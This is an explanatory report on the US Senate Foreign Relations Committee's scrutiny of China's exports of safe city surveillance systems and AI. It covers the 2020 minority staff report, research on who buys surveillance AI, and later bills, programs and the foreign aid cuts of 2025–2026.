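# The Senate Foreign Relations Committee and China's export of surveillance technology and AI

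## What China sells abroad and what the committee can do about it

The United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations handles diplomacy, treaties and foreign aid. Since 2020 its members and staff have also studied how Chinese companies sell cameras, telecommunications networks, data centers and artificial intelligence (AI) to other governments, and how some of those governments use the equipment to watch and control people. Senators on the committee have written bills to help the same governments buy from the United States and its allies instead. The debate is over which sales matter and what Washington could offer in their place, and nobody in it proposes to stop all Chinese technology exports. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls that goal neither realistic nor desirable,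 since much of the trade consists of harmless consumer goods.

### The committee's powers and their limits

A member of the Senate's majority party chairs the committee. In the Congress that began in January 2025, the chairman is James Risch, a Republican from Idaho. Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat from New Hampshire, is the ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. The *U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations Rules of Procedure* (2025), published in the Congressional Record, lists nineteen subjects in the committee's current jurisdiction, including the diplomatic service, foreign aid, foreign loans, the United Nations and the World Bank.

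Much of the committee's work happens in hearings. The chairman calls them, but the ranking member may invite as many nongovernmental witnesses as the chairman's side. A majority of members can vote to subpoena people or documents. Staff of either party can also publish reports. A minority staff report comes from the minority party's staff and does not represent the views of the whole committee.

Members also vote on bills and on the president's nominees for ambassador and senior State Department posts, often in the same meeting. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2025) lists three nominees and several bills on the agenda for June 5. The committee can "report" a bill, meaning approve it and send it to the full Senate, only if more than half its members are physically present, including at least one from each party, and most of those present agree. The majority party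 therefore cannot report anything if every member of the other party stays away.

Finally, the committee oversees the State Department. *Committee on Foreign Relations (Senate)*, a Congressional Record index of the committee's business in 2026, lists a hearing with Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the department's funding and the conflict with Iran. Formal investigations are rarer. The Lugar Center's *Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, part of a project that grades congressional oversight, counts 127 hearings by the committee in the Congress of 2021–2022 and classes only one as investigative oversight. The committee has likewise examined Chinese technology mostly through staff research and policy hearings.

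A bill reported by the committee still has to pass the Senate and the House of Representatives and get the president's signature. The committee can authorize a program, which means permitting it and setting a spending limit, but under the *Standing Rules of the Senate* the Appropriations Committee decides on the funds.

The same rules give export controls to a different committee, Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. These controls are legal limits on what American companies may ship abroad, such as advanced chips to a Chinese camera maker. One of the committee's subcommittees covers export controls and export financing, and the full committee questions the officials in charge. The only listed witness at its 2022 hearing, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Export Controls*, was Alan Estevez, then head of the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls.

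This division of labor explains a lot about the bills in later sections. Senators on Foreign Relations have little direct say over what reaches Chinese manufacturers, and no American committee can forbid a Chinese company to sell cameras to Ghana. But they can change the help that American diplomats and aid programs give Ghana when it decides what to buy.

### Which sales count as a threat

The committee's Democratic staff supplied the main term in this debate, "digital authoritarianism." *The New Big Brother* (2020), a minority staff report that Robert Menendez commissioned as ranking member, defines it as the use of information and communications technology "products and services to surveil, repress, and manipulate domestic and foreign populations." The report cites a 2019 Brookings Institution paper by Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole for the idea.

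The staff then distinguish economic problems from security problems. When Chinese companies win customers from American ones in a free market, the United States has an economic problem but not necessarily a security problem. The security problem begins when sales weaken democratic values and help a government control its people. At best, in the staff's account, China sells powerful surveillance tools to authoritarian governments without considering the consequences. At worst, networks and data centers are only the groundwork, and China also trains these governments to regulate the internet and the society that uses it.

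The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. The staff concede in a preface on the coronavirus pandemic that democracies and dictatorships often run the same or very similar systems, and that the difference lies in law, transparency and political culture. A sales record alone is therefore not enough to tell which kind of sale took place. The staff's examples of spreading digital authoritarianism include a mass face recognition program in Zimbabwe, but also Huawei's advice to Kenya on a national technology plan and a Chinese start-up's bid for a camera contract in Singapore.

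### How a safe city system works

The dispute centers on the safe city system, a package of cameras, networks, databases and analysis software run from a police or city command center. "Smart city" is a broader label that also covers traffic, energy use and public health. For Ghana's system, the Export-Import Bank of China (China Exim Bank), a state bank, offered a $200 million credit for 8,400 AI-enabled cameras, two data centers and an analytics platform, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon.

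A city surveillance system starts with cameras on streets and at junctions. Ecuador's national system, ECU-911, has more than 4,000 high-definition cameras, plus thermal imaging units and drones with night vision. Fiber-optic cable or a mobile network carries the pictures to a data center. A company that built the country's telephone network has an advantage here, and Huawei uses its contacts from earlier telecom contracts to sell city systems.

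Servers in the data center store the video. How well the police can search it usually depends on which other records the operator connects, such as identity photographs, driver's licenses, vehicle registrations, and lists of wanted people. Local law and the operator's settings determine how long the video is kept and who may search it.

AI is used mostly in the next step, matching. Face recognition software finds a face in the picture, turns it into a string of numbers and compares that string with those of the faces on file. If two strings are similar enough to meet a threshold set by the operator, the software raises an alert or returns a ranked list of candidates. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Democratic staff noted in 2020 that accuracy depended on lighting and camera position, and that the technology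 was improving. License plates are easier to match because the software only has to read the characters and look them up. Other programs flag unusual movement. Such software lets a small team follow one person across a city or search weeks of recordings, whereas people watching the screens would miss most of the video from a city's thousands of cameras.

The alerts arrive in the command center, where officers see them beside live video and can send out a patrol. Ecuador has 16 regional centers, and its software sends evidence directly to prosecutors. The vendor also sells training and maintenance, and sometimes runs the system day to day. A Chinese state bank often lends the money for all of it.

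The buyer's own police and ministries see the data first, and for residents of a repressive state that is a more immediate danger than the vendor's access. What the vendor can see depends on the contract and the system's design. It may see a great deal if it hosts the data in its own cloud or logs in to do maintenance, but little if the system runs on servers inside a ministry with no remote connection. CloudWalk, the Chinese company behind Zimbabwe's program, got access to the country's face images as part of the deal and used them to improve its software.

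Beijing could in turn press the vendor. Chilukuri and Scanlon argue that Chinese cloud companies have few legal means to resist a demand under China's security and intelligence laws. Philippine legislators made the same point about a $400 million, 12,000-camera Huawei project that Manila scrapped in 2022. Huawei has always denied that it would hand over customers' data.

The best-known report of Chinese-built systems sending data to China concerns the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which Chinese firms built and equipped. *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that technicians there had found that the servers had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. Chinese officials and the African Union's leadership denied the story. The case is evidence about the risk in Chinese-built computer systems generally, but it involved an office building, so it provides little evidence of how often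 police camera networks leak.

It can even be unclear which country a system comes from. In São Paulo, Chilukuri and Scanlon visited a surveillance company whose cameras combine Chinese hardware with American chips and AI software of American origin. Brazilian police run French face recognition software on cameras from Hikvision and Dahua, the two big Chinese makers.

### The Digital Silk Road

Safe city contracts are part of a much larger trade. In a 2015 white paper, the Chinese government announced the Digital Silk Road as part of its Belt and Road Initiative, which is best known for roads, railways and ports abroad. The Digital Silk Road covers telecommunications networks, land and undersea cables, cloud computing and smart cities. Xi Jinping, China's leader, promoted it at the first Belt and Road forum in May 2017, and by 2019 officials were calling it an initiative in its own right.

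The name "Digital Silk Road" has since become less common. At least 146 countries have signed agreements to join the Belt and Road, but only 16 have signed one for the Digital Silk Road, and none since 2020. American and allied governments had begun to treat the label as proof of state involvement, which made it a liability for the companies. Chilukuri and Scanlon therefore ignore the label and count all "state-enabled" spread of Chinese digital infrastructure and technology, meaning sales that benefit from subsidies at home, diplomatic help, training programs or loans, whether or not Beijing directs them. This method captures the scale more accurately, but it also includes much of the ordinary commerce that the Democratic staff set aside in 2020, so large totals for the Digital Silk Road should not be read as totals for surveillance exports.

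By this broad count, Chinese technology and telecom firms had investments or projects in at least 165 countries, including Britain, by 2022. Digital Silk Road investment grew by 794 percent in 2022 and 905 percent in 2023. It therefore rose roughly ninetyfold in two years, so the 2021 base must have been very small.

Financing has also shifted from state banks toward private companies. China Exim Bank and the China Development Bank, the two state banks that carry out government policy abroad, cut their Belt and Road and Digital Silk Road lending by 86 percent between 2016 and 2024. Private companies were minor investors in 2020 but accounted for nearly 60 percent of the investment by 2023. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, estimates that only about a tenth of Digital Silk Road projects from 2015 to 2022 had direct state-backed loans. Safe cities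 seem to be an exception, since state banks financed or offered to finance the systems in Ghana, Ecuador and the Philippines. State lending may also increase again, because after a Belt and Road forum in October 2023 Xi told both banks to open new lending windows worth nearly $100 billion in all.

China's position varies greatly by product and is strongest in smart cities. Chilukuri and Scanlon, whose figures run to mid-2025, report Chinese surveillance technology in more than 80 countries and smart city products in more than 100. Hikvision and Dahua account for 60 percent of the world's surveillance camera sales. Counts of Huawei's projects vary with the definition. Chilukuri and Scanlon write in one place that the company has built 160 smart cities and in another that it has served more than 700 cities. They also put the world market at nearly $4 billion by 2030, which is hard to believe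 when single national contracts run to $200 million or $400 million.

American companies lead the world market for cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held more than 60 percent of it in 2024, while Alibaba and Tencent together held 6 percent. But in Southeast Asia, Chinese providers run most of the active cloud regions (clusters of data centers that serve one area) in Indonesia and Singapore, and all of those in Thailand and the Philippines. The number of regions shows where a government can find a Chinese provider operating locally, but not how much business each region does.

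AI models are the newest export. By July 2025 people had downloaded the American chatbot ChatGPT 910 million times and its Chinese rival DeepSeek 125 million times. Downloads understate China's reach, because DeepSeek and Alibaba release open models that any company can run on its own machines, as the Saudi oil company Aramco does with DeepSeek's. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, some months behind the strongest American ones. Huawei and its partners also sell "AI in a box", a single unit of chips, models and software that customers can install on their own premises. Chips are the weak point in China's AI exports. In 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI processors, and the government disowned it soon afterward.

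### Why governments buy

Low prices are the most obvious reason buyers choose Chinese equipment. Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE have at times bid at least 30 percent below Western companies for network equipment, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Democratic staff cite a Dutch 5G contract on which Huawei underbid Sweden's Ericsson by 60 percent. Subsidies in China make such bids possible. Both figures are for telephone networks, and comparable ones for safe city systems are harder to find.

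Credit matters as much to a government short of cash. Chilukuri and Scanlon put Chinese export credit at $39 billion, about 14 times the $2.7 billion the United States provided in 2022. The loans tend to carry low interest and long grace periods, but China Exim Bank typically requires the borrower to spend at least half the money on goods from Chinese vendors.

Chinese technology is also easier to buy. One Chinese company can deliver the equipment, software, maintenance and financing, while a buyer of American technology would have to deal with several companies and agencies, each with its own rules and timetable. A business owner in Jakarta told Chilukuri and Scanlon that China lets its local partners "press the easy button." Corruption may also motivate some purchases. A Kenyan lawyer has alleged that Chinese firms routinely pay kickbacks of 10 to 30 percent of a contract's value.

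Many buyers have a real crime problem and want to be seen acting on it. The systems' effect on crime is much less certain. Huawei claimed that crime fell by nearly half in 2015 in the parts of Kenya where it had installed its system, but the country's National Police Service recorded a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. In Brazil, several towns agreed to running costs they could not keep paying, and the suppliers responded by keeping the price the same and adding services such as flood monitoring.

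American warnings about spying have had little effect on this calculation. Many officials remember Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance and suspect that Washington mainly wants to protect its own access to the world's data. "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese," some told Chilukuri and Scanlon. Washington also has no complete smart city package to compete with China's, a gap that the Tech PATH Act of 2026 is meant to address.

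## The 2020 staff report and the evidence for its claims

The committee's Democratic staff published *The New Big Brother* on July 21, 2020, three and a half months before a presidential election. Menendez had asked two staff members, Michael Schiffer and Daniel Ricchetti, to lead the study, which took about a year. The report was a party document as well as research. In the committee's press release for the launch, *Ranking Member Menendez Publishes New Minority Report*, Menendez's side described it as part of a series that also assessed "the Trump Administration's failure" to protect American diplomacy and security.

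The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Democratic staff based the report on government documents, think tank studies, news reports, and interviews with former American officials and outside experts. They do not mention talking to Chinese companies or to the governments that bought from them. For the country cases, they relied mostly on journalists. Almost everything on Venezuela comes from a 2018 Reuters investigation, and most of the Ecuador case comes from a 2019 New York Times article. The staff's own contribution was to compare the cases and argue that they form a pattern.

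### From Xinjiang to the United Nations

According to the staff report, the Chinese government built a system of digital control at home, now exports it, and is trying to write it into international rules. The claim about domestic control is the best documented. China was deploying more than 200 million surveillance cameras, and companies were profiting from repression. Hikvision and Dahua won at least $1.2 billion in contracts for 11 large surveillance projects in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where, according to the State Department, China had detained possibly more than two million Uyghurs and other Muslims.

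The evidence on international rules is more mixed. In 2011 and 2015, China, Russia and several Central Asian states proposed a United Nations code of conduct that would have committed countries to curb information that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment." Huawei and its partners were promoting a redesign of the internet's basic protocol at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency then led by a Chinese secretary-general. Britain, Sweden and the United States feared the redesign would give state-run internet providers too much control.

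But the staff also report Chinese failures. At China's first World Internet Conference in 2014, the organizers slipped a draft declaration under attendees' hotel room doors around midnight, and the closing speakers never mentioned it. In 2020 a Singaporean with American backing beat China's candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization. Some of the report's figures are also weaker evidence than the staff suggest. The staff cite China's prominence in 3GPP, the industry partnership that sets mobile phone standards, but the Chinese share of leadership posts there rose only from 17 percent (9 of 53) in 2012 to 19 percent (11 of 58) in 2017.

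### The country cases

Venezuela is the strongest case. In 2017 the Chinese company ZTE received an undisclosed share of $70 million to build a central database and a mobile payment system for the Fatherland Card, an identity card that Venezuelans need to get medicine, pensions and subsidized fuel. By late 2018 ZTE employees were working inside the unit of the state telephone company that manages the database. According to people who ran the system, it stores family details, income, medical history, social media presence, party membership and whether the holder voted, though not for whom. The government gave cardholders cash prizes for civic duties such as rallying voters. The idea of a national card was about a decade old by then, so it did not come from ZTE, but the company supplied the technology and its staff stayed to help run it.

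For Central Asia, the staff mostly document purchases. Uzbekistan signed a $1 billion deal with Huawei in April 2019, which the staff describe as an expansion of surveillance. Tashkent, the capital, then had 883 cameras that recorded movements and reported speeding. Huawei was to upgrade them to "digitally manage political affairs," a phrase the staff take from a magazine article and do not explain. The Chinese news report they cite for the deal has a headline about investment in Uzbekistan's digital infrastructure as a whole, so the share for surveillance could be much smaller than $1 billion. In Tajikistan, Huawei's 2013 safe city project cost $22 million, nearly all of it a loan, and put cameras along the capital's roads and over its parks and monuments. The staff give no example of political use in either country.

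Kyrgyzstan gets only a sentence, but it may be the most instructive case. Its government withdrew from a $60 million Huawei safe city project in March 2018, then chose a Russian company, Vega, that November for the first phase of a similar traffic monitoring system. One traffic system is slim evidence, but it suggests that a government that drops Huawei may still want surveillance and may not buy it from a democracy. It also counts against the idea that China can push its systems on weak neighbors at will.

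Ecuador became interested in a surveillance system when officials visiting Beijing for the 2008 Olympics toured the city's. Three years later, President Rafael Correa's government began installing its own, with Chinese loans and a commitment to send China large amounts of oil. Huawei and CEIEC, a Chinese state company, built most of it. More than 3,000 people work in its monitoring centers. The system can track phones, and its recordings also go to the domestic intelligence agency, which has a history of harassing political opponents.

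In Quito, New York Times reporters found that the police had 30 officers to watch 800 cameras. The staff conclude that the system probably suits spying on individuals better than fighting crime. This is plausible for an agency that wants to follow a few known opponents, but 30 people cannot watch a whole city for dissent either. Correa left office in 2017. His successor kept the cameras, and the staff stress that the equipment outlasted the government that bought it. But his successor also reversed many of his autocratic policies, so the equipment did not stop the country from changing course.

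The Zimbabwe case is mainly about the face images that CloudWalk obtained through its 2018 agreement. The images were valuable because face recognition software works best on the populations its developers trained it on. The staff present access to this data as a commercial advantage for China over American and European developers. Hikvision separately agreed to donate face recognition cameras and software for airports and border posts. The staff do not name any Zimbabwean whom the police identified or arrested with the technology.

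The staff report includes few responses from companies. After the Washington Post reported that Huawei had helped build North Korea's wireless network, Huawei told the newspaper that it had no business presence there but did not dispute the reporting. The staff report includes no reply from ZTE, CEIEC or CloudWalk to the country cases.

### What the staff proposed

The staff wanted Congress to create a research center and an industry consortium to develop an American alternative to Chinese 5G equipment. A Digital Rights Promotion Fund would give grants to activists, nonprofits and think tanks working against abusive surveillance, especially in the countries where it was spreading. An International Digital Infrastructure Corporation, an independent nonprofit, would offer foreign countries grants and cheap loans to buy American-made digital infrastructure. The staff also asked Congress to set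 up a State Department office for cyber issues and to pass a bill, with two sponsors from each party, authorizing the Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools.

The proposed infrastructure corporation comes closest to what buyers wanted, since cheap credit is a large part of China's appeal. But a fund for American-made goods could not have paid for 5G radio equipment. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Democrats concede in their short list of findings that no American company supplied it, and that countries avoiding Chinese products turned to Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. The recommendations on that list do not include the corporation, and none of the proposals was specifically for cameras or city systems.

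### What Biegun told the committee

Deputy Secretary of State Stephen Biegun testified the day after the report's publication. Biegun was blunter about China's motives than the Democratic staff, who had allowed that China might simply be selling the technology without considering the consequences. In a prepared statement, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Advancing Effective U.S. Competition with China* (2020), Biegun called support for compliant autocrats a key element of China's strategy and said China exports know-how that helps authoritarian governments "track, reward, and punish citizens." Biegun also said that more than a dozen African countries had imported Huawei's AI surveillance technology, but did not name them or give an example of misuse. A week before the testimony, the State Department had announced visa restrictions on some employees of Chinese technology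 companies, including Huawei, for materially supporting governments that violate human rights.

The parties agreed on the threat but disagreed about the response. Menendez said the administration was asking the right questions but mistook confrontation for competition and drove away the allies it needed. Risch, who also chaired the committee then, praised the administration's record and said his China bill was not meant to block China.

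Menendez also asked in writing whether the pressure on other countries to avoid Huawei had worked, given how many were still buying from it. Biegun answered that it had, and named eight countries, all in Europe, that had recently adopted strong security measures for their 5G networks. His answer is good evidence about telephone networks in rich or fairly rich democracies, but provides very little about police cameras in the countries that worried the staff.

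### Who buys

The staff's figures for China's reach come from Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who counted suppliers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2019. Feldstein found that Huawei supplied AI surveillance technology to at least 50 countries and that Chinese companies together supplied 63. According to a passage quoted in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European AI ethics, he also found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. These counts are now mainly of historical interest, and they count a country with one pilot project the same as one with cameras in every city.

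Beraja, Kao and two other economists have since built a much larger dataset for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They began with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography and confirmed that 313 of them recorded an actual deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies involved, and of others from a financial database listing 2,878 surveillance AI companies. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215.

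To see whether China's position was unusual, Beraja and colleagues compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. China's edge over other exporters in the chance of selling to a given country was 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI. Its sales also leaned toward less democratic buyers. Relative to its other technology exports, and allowing for the buyer's wealth and distance, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such lean. The averages for the world's 100 largest economies give a sense of the scale:

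| Surveillance AI deals per buying country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From Chinese companies | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From American companies | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The staff were right that China sells disproportionately to governments likely to abuse the technology. But mature democracies sign more than twice as many deals, and even among weak democracies and autocracies, Chinese companies account for only about a quarter of the total. Companies from the United States, Germany, Israel and elsewhere also export the technology. American companies' refusals to sell to autocrats seem unlikely to explain why China's sales are skewed toward these governments. Only 3 of the 23 American companies in the data had announced bans that would limit such sales, and the Chinese pattern predates the first ban in 2018.

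The data come largely from companies' own announcements, so they miss secret sales. Contract values are available for only about 5 percent of deals. Among those, the typical size was similar for Chinese and other suppliers, at a little over $20 million. The definition is also broad enough to include Bosch's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, but the results barely change when Beraja and colleagues count only smart city deals.

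### Whether repression rises afterwards

Unrest seems to precede the deals, or at least coincide with them. Among weak democracies and autocracies, Beraja and colleagues found that a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) went with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year. They found no such increase in mature democracies, and none in purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, while Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. This fits the view that local politics drives the trade, with governments buying tools of control when they face unrest at home.

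The finding is only suggestive. The estimates are borderline by the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the measure of unrest includes public demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. The data are also yearly, so they cannot show whether the unrest or the contract came first within a year.

The quality of elections declined between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both follow from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not claim that the purchases caused the decline. Purchases of American technology during unrest were associated with a decline of about the same size, though that estimate is less certain, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to anything specific to Chinese products. Of the 21 autocracies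 and weak democracies that bought the most from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less, but a difference of four countries could easily be due to chance.

Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) comes closer to testing cause and effect. It examines whether transfers of Huawei technology lead to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering, and arrests or other repression over online posts. Carter and Carter compare each country that received the technology with countries that did not but had followed a similar path until then. Digital repression rose after the transfers in autocracies, but they found no effect in democracies, which they attribute to privacy laws, courts and other institutions that punish abuse, and an active civil society.

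This study is the best support for the staff's central claim, but it supports only a narrower version of it. Huawei's equipment appears to make autocracies more repressive, but there is no sign that it turns democracies into autocracies. Even in autocracies, the equipment may not be the cause, because a ruler who has already decided on a crackdown may order it as part of the plan, and the comparison countries cannot fully correct for that. The study also covers only one company and online repression, so it is weaker evidence about street cameras.

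### Whether Beijing intends it

The staff's main evidence of China's intent is the training it gives foreign officials. They cite a report by Freedom House, an American democracy group, that China hosted media officials from dozens of countries in 2018 for seminars on its system of censorship and surveillance. Vietnam, Uganda and Tanzania introduced cybersecurity laws resembling China's after such seminars. But outsiders know little about what the seminars teach, and governments that send officials to Beijing to learn about censorship may well have wanted such laws already. Subsidies are even weaker evidence. Huawei received $222 million in government grants in 2018, which shows that Beijing wants Huawei to do well, but not what it wants Huawei's customers to do with the equipment.

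Ordinary commerce could explain much of the pattern. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that face recognition companies hired by Chinese police forces get access to government video and other data, use it to improve their software, and become more likely to export. A product developed to suppress unrest in China will appeal to rulers who face unrest elsewhere, whether or not anyone in Beijing plans the exports. Countries that receive more Chinese aid are no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, which counts against the idea that Beijing steers the sales through aid. But the economists say they cannot use their data to test whether the government quietly subsidizes sales to autocrats.

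Newer research looks more closely at the Chinese state's involvement. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions. If the claim is true, some of these companies have close ties to the security services, but a company can serve the state at home and still export for profit. *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), by Sheena Greitens, Rana Siu Inboden and Adam Klein for the Strauss Center at the University of Texas, examines surveillance technology together with other Chinese help with political control. In October 2026 the center published a report on Chinese construction of police training facilities in developing countries. Training foreign police is closer to exporting a way of governing than selling them cameras is.

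Beijing denies that it wants to export its model of internet governance. Xi said in 2015 that countries have the right to choose "their own path of cyber development," and a 2017 Chinese strategy paper rejected "cyber hegemony" by any country. The Democratic staff reply that China seems to apply this rule to everyone but itself. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a rule that lets every government control its own internet protects those that censor and spy on their citizens. China can gain customers and allies among such governments without persuading them to adopt its model.

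## Laws, hearings and reports from 2021 to March 2026

Democrats won control of the Senate in January 2021, and Menendez replaced Risch as committee chair. Each already had a plan for competing with China. Risch's was the STRATEGIC Act, a Republican bill he introduced on July 22, 2020, the day after the Democratic staff report came out. It dealt with Chinese subsidies, technology theft, and alternatives to Belt and Road loans. The Senate never voted on it, and in 2021 the two senators wrote a bill together.

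### The Strategic Competition Act

The U.S. Senate's *Strategic Competition Act of 2021* reached the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on April 15, 2021. All 22 members attended the meeting on the bill six days later, and 21 voted for it, according to the committee's transcript. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, cast the only vote against it, according to The Hill's *Senate panel greenlights sweeping China policy bill*.

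The bill covered subjects from Taiwan to fentanyl and would have cost about $15 billion over five years. Senate Democrats' *The Strategic Competition Act of 2021* (2021), a section-by-section summary, lists $500 million of that for a Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership. The State Department would have used the money to help poorer countries expand secure internet access, write open rules for the internet and defend their networks. It would also have promoted American exports of communications technology. The department had run a smaller program of the same name since 2018, so the bill would mainly have enlarged it and given it a legal basis. The partnership would have had $100 million a year for the whole world, half of what China Exim Bank offered Ghana for a single camera system.

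Another section would have required the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the government's development lender, to write a strategy for digital investment abroad. The State Department would have gained a technology partnership office under an ambassador-at-large. The largest related sum was $1.5 billion for a fund to counter Chinese influence, though the fund could pay for many things besides technology. The summary of the digital sections does not mention cameras, face recognition or safe cities, although the chairman's staff had made them central to the debate nine months earlier.

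Senate leaders then put the bill into the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act, a $250 billion package that was mostly about American research and chip factories. The Senate voted 68–30 in late May 2021 to end debate on it, according to Tech Newsday's *Senate Advances Tech Bill To Compete With China* (2021), and passed it on June 8. The House passed a rival version in February 2022. The two chambers could not agree on trade and foreign policy, so their leaders kept the chip subsidies and research programs and dropped most of the rest, including almost all of the committee's own work. President Biden signed the resulting CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022.

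### What became of the 2020 proposals

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, and committees that cannot get a separate vote on their bills often attach them to it. Most of the proposals that became law did so this way.

| Proposal in the 2020 staff report | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Authorize the Open Technology Fund | Enacted January 1, 2021, in the defense act for fiscal year 2021 |
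| Set up a State Department cyber office | Department opened a bureau in April 2022; Congress wrote it into law on December 23, 2022, in the defense act for fiscal year 2023 |
| Create a 5G research center and industry consortium | Not created; the CHIPS and Science Act of August 9, 2022 paid for grants instead |
| Create an International Digital Infrastructure Corporation | Not created |
| Create a Digital Rights Promotion Fund | Not created |

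The 5G money went into two funds that Congress had created in the 2021 defense act but had not yet funded. The Commerce Department's fund received $1.5 billion for open wireless networks, and the State Department's received $500 million over five years for telecommunications security and semiconductor supply chains abroad. Supporters placed much of their hope in Open RAN, short for open radio access network. In an ordinary mobile network, one company supplies the antennas, processing equipment and software, which work properly only with each other. Open RAN uses published standards for the connections between these parts, so an operator can mix suppliers. An American software company could then compete with Huawei without building a whole network.

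The closest equivalent to the proposed infrastructure corporation is the Cyberspace, Digital Connectivity, and Related Technologies Fund (CDT Fund), which Congress established at the State Department on December 22, 2023, in the defense act for fiscal year 2024. The department can use it to help foreign governments and organizations with cybersecurity, trusted networks and technical standards, but it provides assistance rather than the cheap loans that the staff had proposed. The same act authorized the connectivity partnership from the 2021 bill.

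Congress also adopted a small part of the idea for a digital rights fund by making support for human rights one of the CDT Fund's purposes. Overall, it created offices and grant programs, which cost relatively little, and did not take on the risk of lending.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

President Trump froze nearly all foreign aid in January 2025, and his administration later closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee have published two minority staff reports on the results, *When America Pulled Back* (July 14, 2025) and *The Price of Retreat 2.0* (March 10, 2026). Both are openly partisan, but the staff had access to State Department briefings and notices to Congress that outsiders rarely see.

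The cyber bureau lost rank in the State Department's reorganization of July 2025. According to the March report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Democrats, the department dismissed experts on 5G, AI and global data policy, and split the remaining cyber and technology staff among three bureaus. It also closed the office of its special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Some of those dismissed had been working on the White House's own plan to promote AI exports. The report traces the bureau to a "2022 Cyber Diplomacy Act," but the House bill known as the Cyber Diplomacy Act never became law on its own, and the bureau's legal basis is the defense act of December 2022. The report's broader complaint is fair, since the bureau was meant to bring this expertise together.

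The Open Technology Fund had to go to court for money that Congress had already appropriated. The US Agency for Global Media, which runs the government's foreign broadcasting and passes on the fund's grants, had withheld payments. The State Department was also slow to release its separate money for internet freedom in the Middle East. When Iran cut off the internet during mass protests in early 2026, the department had committed 9 percent of the regional democracy funds appropriated for fiscal year 2024. It released more only after the blackout began.

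In March 2025 the administration also ended a $33 million USAID project to develop Open RAN in the Philippines, where Huawei has helped build the 5G networks. The project supported an academy that trained telecom workers from across Southeast Asia. It was small, but both parties had asked for this kind of alternative to Huawei. The Democrats list Open RAN in the Middle East among other stalled or abandoned efforts and blame the administration. But the Politico article they cite is headlined "Congress Pulls the Rug on U.S. Plan to Beat Huawei," so the administration was not solely responsible. Mobile operators had also been slow to adopt Open RAN well before 2025.

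The March report does not mention the CDT Fund. The fund still exists in law, but the technology staff who would help spend its money are fewer and more scattered.

By the Democrats' count, total foreign assistance fell from $53 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $19 billion in 2025, and programs for democracy, human rights and governance lost 70 percent of their funding. They also say the administration canceled more than $14.2 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. That total seems to include money for public broadcasting in the United States, and it combines two cancellations, the larger of which Congress voted for. In February 2026 Congress partly reversed course and, with support from both parties, gave the State Department and foreign aid $19 billion more than the president had requested. But the people who ran the programs are gone, and the staff warn that the money may be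 spent badly without them.

### Two hearings in 2025

Risch became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee again in January 2025 and devoted its first policy hearing of the new Congress to China's influence at home and abroad. In the transcript, *The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China* (2025), he sets out three goals, all concerning what China does inside the United States: closing loopholes in the rules on foreign lobbying, screening visa applicants for intelligence risks, and countering Chinese influence in universities.

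Shaheen spoke more about other countries, but mostly about propaganda. She described how Russia and China repeat each other's false stories, and regretted that Congress had let the State Department's counter-propaganda center expire. She said Beijing had used harassment and disinformation on its own people and "refined them for export abroad." Neither senator mentioned safe cities, Huawei or chip controls in an opening statement, and AI came up only as a target of Chinese spying.

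Peter Mattis, president of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, explained the Communist Party's "united front" work, its effort to bring outside organizations under its influence. He compared it to a senator's campaign placing a committee in every company, school and Elks Club in the state. Mattis wanted the fund for countering Chinese influence to stay strategic and warned against using it to pay for existing programs. He also suggested that the State Department report to Congress whenever it fails to use a power it has been given. Within six months, the administration had frozen nearly all of the fund's projects, according to the Democrats' July report.

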